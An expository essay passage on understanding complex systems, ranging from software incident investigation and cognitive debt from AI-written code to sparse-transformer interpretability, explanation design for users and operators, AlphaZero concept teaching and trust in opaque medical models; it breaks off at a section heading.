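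Engineers also stack modules in layers, each of which hides the details of the one below. A programmer writing payroll software can save a file without knowing how a disk works. A newcomer can therefore learn one layer and rely on the lower ones without studying them, as almost every working programmer does. This works well until something in a lower layer slows down or breaks.

At one company, even listing the files on the main server took minutes. A tool on the server recorded everything the engineers typed and passed it to a logging system. The logging system was waiting for a downstream program, Logstash, which had almost stopped accepting messages, so every command hung until the recording tool timed out. The engineers thought of looking downstream only late in their search, and the server recovered when they shut Logstash down. In Simon's terms, the link between listing files and Logstash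 was so weak that nobody had thought about it, but it could still bring the server to a halt.

### Asking questions of a running system

The company presented this case at a workshop in New York in March 2017, which SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes. SNAFUcatchers was a group made up of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and researchers at Ohio State University. About 20 people attended, and each company brought one incident that its engineers had mostly contained before it became a full outage. (The report takes its name from the snowstorm that stranded the visitors.)

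The engineers in these incidents relied heavily on logs, which are records of what a program did, in order. A related tool, the trace, follows one request through every program that handles it and records how long each takes. A newcomer who wonders why a payslip took nine seconds might see in the trace that the payroll program spent eight and a half seconds waiting for exchange rates, and so learn that the program uses them. Logs and traces show what happened in particular runs, which people can't learn from the code alone.

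The companies also had sophisticated dashboards, but in virtually all cases the engineers searched the logs directly with simple typed commands. SNAFUcatchers explain that people usually set up monitoring for the problems they expect, and that the order of events in a log helps engineers work out causes. This is good evidence that experts find logs useful under pressure, though there was no comparison with teams that lacked them. Logs can also add to the problem, as in the Logstash incident, where each command the engineers typed to investigate the fault created more messages for the blocked logging system.

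Engineers can learn more by changing something and watching what happens, as Arbesman's field biologists do. Small changes are easier to learn from. If a fault appears after ten simultaneous changes, the cause could be any one of them or any of the 45 pairs, but if it appears after one change and disappears when the engineer reverses it, the cause is fairly clear. One site in the report changed as often as twenty times a day. Its staff came to see a failure of the tool that installed the changes as a worse emergency than a failure of the site, because they needed the tool to repair the site quickly.

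A change can affect more of a system than the person making it expects. In another incident, engineers edited the instructions for building a single test server. An automatic updater applied the edit to several hundred working servers, where a new version of the web server software, Apache, failed to start. The update spread in stages, so performance declined gradually while the team looked for the cause. The site kept running on a few servers that had missed the update because their updaters were broken.

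Engineers can also break part of a system on purpose to find out what depends on it, a method called fault injection. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey, for example, switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to respond. A newcomer who watches can learn about undocumented dependencies. Fault injection closely resembles ablation in a neural network and has the same weakness, because a backup may hide what the missing part normally does.

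The workshop provides only indirect evidence for fault injection. The weaknesses behind the incidents had existed for weeks or months before a minor event triggered them, so a deliberate fault might have revealed them earlier. But each incident required several conditions at once. In a system with 100 parts, engineers can switch off each part in turn, and perhaps try many of the 4,950 pairs, but there are 161,700 groups of three. One participant coined the term "dark debt" for such weaknesses, which nobody can see until they cause a failure. The report's cases include the July 2015 failures at United Airlines and the New York Stock Exchange, which Arbesman also uses as examples.

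### Nobody's picture stays up to date

The report opens with what it calls Woods's theorem, after David Woods of Ohio State, which says that as a system gets more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. Despite its name, this is an observation, and the report contains no measurements of how fast accuracy falls. Some arithmetic makes it plausible, though. If a site changes 20 times a day, or about 100 times in a working week, an engineer who spent 15 minutes understanding each change would need 25 hours a week just to keep up.

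Engineers also never see the running software directly. They infer what it is doing from text and graphs on a screen. Their mental models are therefore incomplete, partly wrong and soon out of date. SNAFUcatchers found that experts in every incident were surprised, mostly by dependencies they hadn't known about. The experts did well because they quickly revised their models, and one participant concluded that "our skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately". They formed several hypotheses, tested them with small interventions and dropped the ones that failed. They also knew much of what their colleagues knew, so they could divide the work with little discussion.

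On this view, a team can understand a system better than any of its members does, provided that the members can find each other's knowledge. The companies try to preserve what they learn in postmortems, meetings in which the people involved reconstruct an incident. Participants agreed that these meetings regularly teach people how their own system works, but few people read the written results later. The study covered only three incidents, the companies chose them, and the responses mostly succeeded, so they can't show how often a team's combined understanding is good enough. They do suggest that an incident is one of the best opportunities to improve that understanding.

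### The theory in the programmers' heads

Naur argued that written records do so little because the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and the program's text is secondary. By a theory he meant the knowledge that lets someone do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a payroll program can explain what each part corresponds to in the real world and why it is written that way. They also know how best to change the program when the tax rules change, because they see which existing feature the new rule resembles. Naur thought that no set of written rules could capture this sense of resemblance, any more than rules can capture how people recognise a face.

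His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. Yet in several major cases they proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though that structure already offered a simple solution, which the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly. Later programmers kept changing the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the accumulated additions had made it useless.

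Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that nobody can recover the theory from documents alone. The latter claim seems too strong. He relied on a few cases he had seen or heard about from people involved, and the second group did produce a working compiler, although with help. He also conceded that new programmers could build a theory that fits an old program, but thought that doing so would be expensive and that the new theory would probably differ from the original. The weaker claim, that people lose much of the reasoning behind a design when its authors leave, fits the workshop's experience with postmortems.

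It also limits what modules can do. A newcomer can learn from the interface what the tax module does, but probably not why the boundary is there or whether a new kind of bonus belongs inside it. Naur saw a hint of this in a study of a large commercial system with 500 programmers. The study examined how well modules confined each change and ignored who made the changes and how long they had worked on the system, but it mentioned decisions that programmers had implemented "in the wrong block".

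### Code written by AI

When an AI model writes the code, perhaps no person ever has the theory of the program. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) calls this problem *cognitive debt*, a term that was gaining popularity. Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Developers with cognitive debt may no longer know what the program is supposed to do, how it does it or how to change it, even if the AI's code is perfectly clear.

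Storey, a software engineering researcher, describes a team of students who built a product quickly and got stuck in week seven or eight of the course, unable to make simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Storey doesn't say that an AI wrote their code, so the story mainly shows that working too fast can produce cognitive debt with or without AI.

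*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) defines a person's cognitive debt as understanding too little of a system for a particular task. Kelp similarly holds that how much understanding is enough depends on the context. Because the debt depends on the task, it is easy to miss. A developer may understand enough to add a feature this week but not enough to repair the program when it fails next year. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' views, found that the debt can go unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass.

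The best evidence on how AI help affects learning comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants were programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

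The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give 17%). If the assistant had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The group wasn't significantly faster on average. However, all of its members finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and they probably learned from this, much as the engineers at the workshop learned from incidents.

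The assistant's users differed a lot among themselves. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of them into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
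| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The first and last groups both got their code from the assistant, but the last group then spent a few minutes asking about the code and scored more than twice as high. This comparison is unreliable because the last group had only two members and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The random assignment supports only the overall result, that having this assistant reduced learning on average.

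Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that do the whole task, because their users don't have to think about what to ask. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The quiz also came straight after about half an hour of work with an unfamiliar tool, which is very different from maintaining a program for years. Fan (2026) stresses in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody has shown that AI erodes skills across a whole population, and that current measurements can't settle the question. The participants do seem to have been partly aware of the effect, since those who worked without AI reported learning more.

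Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before users get it, and that teams should record why they made a change as well as what they changed. The first rule may be too demanding if AI produces hundreds of changes a week. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* had the more modest aim of preserving the knowledge they would need for future maintenance and sharing it beyond one person. The study recommends that reviewers ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind a change as well as check that the code works. It also warns that a plausible explanation from an AI may leave people with no lasting understanding.

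Clear module boundaries would make the modest aim more realistic, because an engineer could put off reading the code inside a well-tested tax module until something went wrong there. But these remedies come mostly from experience and common sense. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) points out that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

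Unlike AI-written code, a trained neural network has no named functions, and a programmer could not have written it. Simon's watchmaker argument also gives little reason to expect the network to be nearly decomposable, because training adjusts all the weights together from the start and never has to assemble stable units. Researchers can change the training to encourage separable parts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that their parts would be easier to understand separately. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The share of zeros grew during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. At that level, a neuron with 2,000 possible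 connections keeps about two. Because it can't spread a concept across hundreds of other neurons, training favors giving each concept a few parts of its own.

The researchers trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gives the right answer a probability of 86%. They fixed every part of the model outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well overall.

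The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another neuron's signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The model then writes the matching mark.

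The circuit's main components have 41 connections, most of which lead elsewhere in the network. The circuit still works when the rest of the network is held at its average, which is close to Simon's condition that a part should depend on the others only in an aggregate way. But the researchers found it by starting from a known task. Another circuit, which counts brackets, has 283 connections to the rest of the network, or 1,500 if we include some parts that the simple account leaves out. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

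The researchers put the bracket circuit to a harder test by using it to predict a mistake the model would make. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets instead of one. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the inner list is longer and there are 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly predict one. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, the researchers studied only three circuits in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

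### What readability costs

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more weights set to zero have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. The researchers expect to make the method more efficient, but think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They also haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

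Sparsity may not be the only way to get readable parts, since most of the neurons in Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements. But readable neurons can still have tangled connections, and a sparse model has far fewer connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, including the small language model Pythia-70m. The zeros need no explanation, so this covers a large part of the network. However, the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

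Because people will go on using dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model alongside it and added bridges, which translate each model's activations into the other's before each layer of attention or neurons. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded output close to that of the dense model alone when the computation started in one model and crossed a bridge into the other.

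A researcher can then find a meaningful part of the sparse model, change its activation, and carry the change across the bridge to the dense model. When the researchers altered the part that distinguishes double from single quotation marks, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A second experiment, which changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

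These results are preliminary because they come from two tasks and a dense model with only four layers. They show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways the bridges can translate, but the dense model might still use that information differently. As with the simplified networks that Friedman and colleagues studied, the sparse model could match the original on familiar text and differ elsewhere. For the largest models, the researchers suggest building a bridged sparse model only for a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would take much less computing, but someone would first have to choose the right examples of deception.

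### Networks with named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, researchers name the parts before training, whereas in a sparse model they find the parts first and then try to name them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models in 2020, with knee X-rays as one of their examples. One network takes the X-ray and estimates a list of features that doctors already have words for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A second, simpler model grades the arthritis from this list alone. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that entry and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues found that such models could be about as accurate as ordinary networks on the tasks they tried.

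The list of concepts is a narrow interface between two modules. A doctor can understand the second module completely without knowing how the first one processes an X-ray, though the first remains as opaque as before. The method also requires people to know which concepts matter and to label them in the training images. That is feasible for knee X-rays, but nobody could write a complete list of the concepts that appear in a language model's output. Sparse models don't need a list, but they require far more computing.

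The interface can also leak, meaning that it passes on information that the names of its entries don't mention. The first network usually passes on a number such as 0.81 for "bone spur", not a plain yes. If training leads it to use 0.81 for older patients and 0.84 for younger ones, the second module can take age into account although age isn't on the list. A doctor who read only the names would then be wrong about what the grade depends on. Engineers can check for leaks by rounding every entry to yes or no. If the accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the numbers contained information that the names leave out, although some of it may be legitimate, such as the probability the network gave for the spur.

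## How can autonomous systems be explained to people in steps?

A doctor who corrects the entry for a bone spur in a network's list of concepts didn't build the network and will never retrain it. Most people who deal with automated systems are in a similar position. They operate a system, supervise it or want to learn from it, and what they know about how it works comes from explanations. An explanation short enough to read has to simplify, and designers can choose what to give up.

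Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish two qualities that an explanation can lose, soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it says is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Suppose a music service chooses songs by weighing seven features, such as tempo and loudness, and by looking at what 15 similar listeners play. The explanation "It picks loud songs" is unsound, because the service follows no such rule. A list of five of the 15 listeners is sound but incomplete. In the comparison of the driver, the mechanic and the engineer, soundness would correspond roughly to accuracy and completeness to breadth.

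To see which matters more, the researchers built a service of this kind and recruited 17 people with no background in computer science. The program found artists by comparing each person's taste with that of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm. It chose songs with 100 decision trees, each of which asks a series of questions about a song's features and then votes. Participants listened to up to eight songs, read explanations on paper, and told a researcher why they thought the program had picked each one. There were four versions of the explanations:

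| Version | Account of how the program chose a song | Similar listeners listed | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Four of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | No |
| Sound, less complete | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Complete, less sound | One question that imitates the 100 | 15 | Yes |

Three of the four people who understood the program best had the first version, which the researchers had expected to overwhelm people. Most of those with the medium version, which the researchers had expected to work best, scored near the bottom. Completeness seemed to help most. People with more complete explanations were better at describing how the program found artists, while those with the sound but less complete version had some of the worst mental models.

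Reducing soundness caused a different problem. People who got the complete but less sound explanations were the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort, but this group also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them couldn't understand why the sheets kept covering loudness but never energy. This participant was right to be suspicious, since the program did use other features. But people couldn't tell what kind of fault they had noticed, and on average the group rated its explanations as slightly more sound than complete.

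Each version had only four or five participants, so these results are only suggestive. Each version also changed several things at once, so the flow chart alone may have caused much of the difference. Few people used the flow chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet.

Even with a complete explanation, including a sheet that listed all the information the program used, every participant at some point assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that one prevents the false conclusions people tend to draw from the other.

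### Learning a system by correcting it

The sessions took up to two hours, longer than most people would spend finding out why a system recommended a song. People have a reason to read explanations if they can change the system. Kulesza and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had no control over a system's reasoning took very little interest in explanations of any kind.

A functional mental model of a system is enough to use it, while a structural model includes how and why it works. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) uses the example of a light switch. Someone with a functional model knows that flipping the switch turns on the light, while someone with a structural model also knows that the switch closes a circuit, and can apply this to many other circuits. Similarly, a listener using a music service can skip a bad song with only a functional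 model, but to stop the service from choosing more songs like it, they need to know something about how it chooses.

In 2015, Kulesza and three of the same colleagues tested an approach they called explanatory debugging, in which a program explains each prediction and the user corrects the explanation. Their program sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, by counting words. Suppose "Toronto" is three times as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages, and "pitch" is twice as common in baseball messages. If the program has no other evidence about a message with both words, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of hockey, a 60% chance. A user who knows that Toronto also has a baseball team can make that word neutral. The odds then become 2 to 1 in favour of baseball, and the message moves to that folder. Other messages that mention Toronto may move too, which shows the user that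 the program counts words and doesn't understand the messages.

The researchers chose a simple sorting method so that the explanations could be sound and complete without being long. They also wanted users to see the effect of each correction immediately and be able to undo it. A comparison group used a traditional version, which they could teach only by putting messages in the right folder. The people who could correct explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked and were up to twice as efficient at correcting its mistakes.

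Those people could both see the explanations and change them, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Few systems are also as simple as this one. A language model has no short list of word counts that a user could edit, and a steering vector changes the model's behaviour in ways that even researchers can't fully predict.

### Holding back the detail

Designers can also keep an explanation sound and complete but show only a little of it at first. This is called progressive disclosure, and it began as a way to simplify controls. UX Tigers, a website about interface design, describes a 1984 experiment at IBM in which John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers blocked the advanced functions of a word processor for beginners. Beginners who chose one of these functions from the menu got a message that it was not available, so they couldn't get lost in it.

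Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied the idea to explanations. They built a program that rates how positive a piece of writing is, from 0 to 100. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word as the person typed, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Both calculated the rating in the same way, by adding up weights for 600 words.

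Before trying either version, people expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. One wrote, "I can see how it works." Then 74 people used both versions to write about an emotional experience. Afterwards, exactly half preferred the coloured words and half the plain gauge, and on average they trusted the two about equally.

Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference. Others trusted the program less because the colours exposed its mistakes. One person thought the word "isolated" expressed the most negative thought in the text, but the program had marked it as unimportant. Nobody could notice such a mistake with the plain gauge. Almost a quarter of the people who preferred the gauge said it took the whole text into account, when it only added up words.

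Detail also lowered trust when the program was right. The program gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which puzzled several people in a second study, even though research has linked frequent use of "I" to depression. Some also assumed that the rating was the ratio of green words to red ones. If the scale starts at 50, four mildly positive words add 3 points each, and "upset" subtracts 20, the rating is 42, which is below the middle although four of the five coloured words are green. A case like this confused one participant, who eventually worked out that some words must count for more than others.

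The second study consisted of interviews with 12 students. Half of them saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Some wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. One asked whether pressing the button again would show more, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Springer and Whittaker therefore suggest a series of steps:

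1. The program shows only the rating.
2. The first press of the button brings up one sentence about how the program works.
3. The second press highlights the few words that counted most.
4. Further presses show the remaining words, then how the researchers collected the data and built the model.

They didn't test the full series. In later experiments, they found that people were more likely to consult such information while still figuring out how the system works, which supports letting users decide when to ask.

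Their advice to begin with simple feedback that hides possible errors is harder to accept. The program was off by about 16 points on average, so people who trusted it less after seeing its mistakes had learned something true. This hardly matters for a mood meter, but someone who relies on a medical prediction should learn about its likely errors before they think to press a button. A first screen can be brief and still give the usual size of the error.

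*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a 2026 study with 32 participants, comes closer to testing gradual explanation. It compared short and detailed explanations of the data used to train a system. People who could open the details gradually took in much more than those with a summary, but reported about the same mental load. People who got all the details at once weren't consistently better at criticising the data than those who had only the summary. Participants found the summaries most comfortable, so a designer who relied only on users' preferences would probably have left the details out.

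### What a drone is doing, and why

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of information that an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts on its own, should give its operator. Level 1 is what the agent is doing and what its goal is. Level 2 is why it is doing that, including the limits it has to work within. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen and how uncertain that prediction is. For example, a display might show that a drone is flying to the north gate (level 1) because it is the closest drone with a working camera (level 2), and that it should arrive in four minutes with enough battery for ten more minutes (level 3).

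Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues added the levels one at a time in an experiment published in 2016. Participants directed a simulated group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a program recommended a best plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the plan it recommended as best was wrong because the program lacked some information, such as what the commander wanted. Each participant did eight missions with level 1 only, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three.

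With more levels, people were better at accepting the program's recommendation when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They also trusted the program more, and their workload and response times didn't increase.

This result is better than that of the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where explanations made people accept more advice but didn't help them spot the wrong advice. One likely reason is that the operators knew things the program didn't. If it justified a plan by its speed, and the commander had asked for secrecy, the operators could tell from that reason what was wrong with the plan. Someone pricing a used car seldom knows anything relevant that the adviser doesn't.

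More information doesn't always help operators. Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy with help from an agent that suggested route changes. People who saw the agent's reasons were less likely to accept bad suggestions without thinking. But when the agent also gave information that was open to interpretation, over-reliance increased again.

Operators can also learn something useful before they start. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions between simulated ships. Some of them read in the instructions which facts about the situation the aid used, and they followed its advice more often and did better at the task than the others. This is compatible with Springer and Whittaker's findings, because the instructions were short and came before the work began, whereas the coloured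 words in their study kept appearing while people were trying to write.

### Grading transparency from 0 to 5

People other than operators also need explanations. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, the bodies that certify a system as safe, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, so a system gets five grades and no overall score. Separate grades make sense because a good recording of the minutes before a robot's accident helps an investigator but not the person who lives with the robot.

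Suppose a care robot reminds a man called Frank to take his pills and brings him things from the kitchen. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the standard asks for | What Frank gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents that describe how the system behaves, with examples | A booklet about what the robot does at pill time |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation in which he can practise refusing a reminder |
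| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | "I came in because your pill box is still closed." |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | "If you fell and didn't answer me, I would call your daughter." |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | Short spoken reasons for Frank, and more technical ones for a visiting nurse |

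The fourth level is especially useful because Frank can discover a mistaken belief before it matters. The pilots who didn't know what the automatic throttle would do at 40 knots could have asked their system, if they had thought to. But someone who has never wondered whether the robot can call for help during a power cut won't ask about it. Training material can raise such questions, so the second level remains useful even in a robot that reaches the fourth.

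The grades show which kinds of explanation a system offers, which an assessor can check by looking for the documents and functions. They don't measure how much Frank understands. Two robots could both reach level 3 even if one gives the real cause of its actions and the other gives a plausible simplification, which is less sound in Kulesza's terms. To find the difference, someone would have to compare the explanations with the robot's records or ask Frank to predict what the robot will do next. The standard also doesn't specify which level a particular robot needs, although some laws now require a degree of transparency.

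### Agents that show their plans

AI agents built on language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, and many write out a plan before they act. In 2025, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied whether this helps people supervise them. Their 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, some of them risky, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much participants could change the plan and supervise the agent as it carried out the steps.

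The agent worked well when the plan was good and people got involved in carrying it out when necessary. But people readily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. A plan is mostly level 1 information in Chen's model, because it describes what the agent intends to do. It may leave out the assumptions behind the steps or what the agent expects to go wrong. For example, the step "Pay the bill from the current account" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the rent is due tomorrow.

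Approving each step gives people another chance to catch a mistake, but it takes time. If an agent takes 200 steps and a person spends 15 seconds on each, checking them takes 50 minutes, which may be longer than the task would have taken without the agent. A designer could have the agent ask for approval only before steps that are hard to undo, such as payments, and log the other steps in a record the user can open later. That would be progressive disclosure ordered by risk. The study doesn't show whether people would then read the record.

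### Chess puzzles from a machine

People sometimes want to learn from a system that outperforms them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in its network that people don't have and teach them to four grandmasters.

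AlphaZero evaluates a position by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it chose with those along a worse one. They then looked for a direction on which the chosen continuation scored at least as high as the worse one at every move. For example, the direction (1, 0, −1) gives activations of (3, 2, 1) a score of 3 − 1 = 2, and activations of (2, 2, 2) a score of 0. Each direction they found was a candidate concept.

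To find which candidate concepts were useful for teaching, the researchers used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student and trained it on positions that illustrated each concept. They kept concepts that the student didn't already know and that helped it find the final version's moves in new positions. The first requirement alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of those that remained, because these were no easier to describe in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of human games.

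The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve about a dozen puzzles, four for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
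|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, inviting the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and only then moved it to the natural one. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the opponent's king by drawing the pawn forward, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

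The grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that, so it is probably real.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The study had no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero solutions, and the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The researchers accept this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept. The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters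 often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one.

Been Kim, one of the researchers, draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The puzzles had to fall within this range. They were too hard for the grandmasters at first, but the grandmasters knew enough chess to understand AlphaZero's answers. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from them. The right first step in an explanation therefore depends on the learner as well as the system.

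Putting an idea into words is one of the abilities that Hills lists, and a grandmaster who finds the right move may still be unable to do it. The players' comments suggest that they understood some of the reasoning, but Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of that magazine's article, notes that it is hard to tell how completely. The article also suggests that the method may not work as well in science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A chess player only needs to find the move, but a physicist who learned to recognise the right answer this way would still have to explain it to other physicists.

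## How much understanding is enough to put a system to use?

A doctor who follows a program's advice without being able to explain it may be right to do so, but is risking a patient's life, whereas a grandmaster who copies a move from AlphaZero that they can't explain risks losing a game of chess. Some people think a good record of results can replace understanding, while others think nobody should make serious decisions with a model they can't interpret. Many regulators fall between these views and ask for more understanding as the stakes rise.

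### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They had good evidence from patients that both drugs work. Some medical ethicists think doctors should treat opaque computer models the same way. If careful trials show that a model diagnoses better than the alternatives, a hospital that rejects it because nobody can explain it will misdiagnose more patients. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a strong version of this view by Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors are obliged to use whatever leads to the best health outcomes on average.

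Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that patients did just as well with smaller operations.

A more general defence of relying on results comes from Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, who were writing about computer simulations. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation. They argue that a researcher is still justified in believing its result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives true results most of the time. The researcher also needs reasons to think it is reliable, which can come from four places. Suppose engineers simulate how a bridge moves in the wind:

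- **Verification and validation:** they check that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements from a wind tunnel.
- **Robustness:** differently built simulations predict the same movement.
- **Track record:** earlier simulations of this kind were right about other bridges.
- **Expert knowledge:** experienced engineers find the result credible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

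*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies this account to medical AI, and Durán has since extended it to a broader range of algorithms. Part of the account is harder to apply to neural networks. Engineers can compare a bridge simulation with the equations it should solve, but nobody has written down the rule a network should follow when it reads an X-ray. Engineers can still check that the network's code runs correctly, but most of the evidence has to come from its results.

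### When a good record stops being a guide

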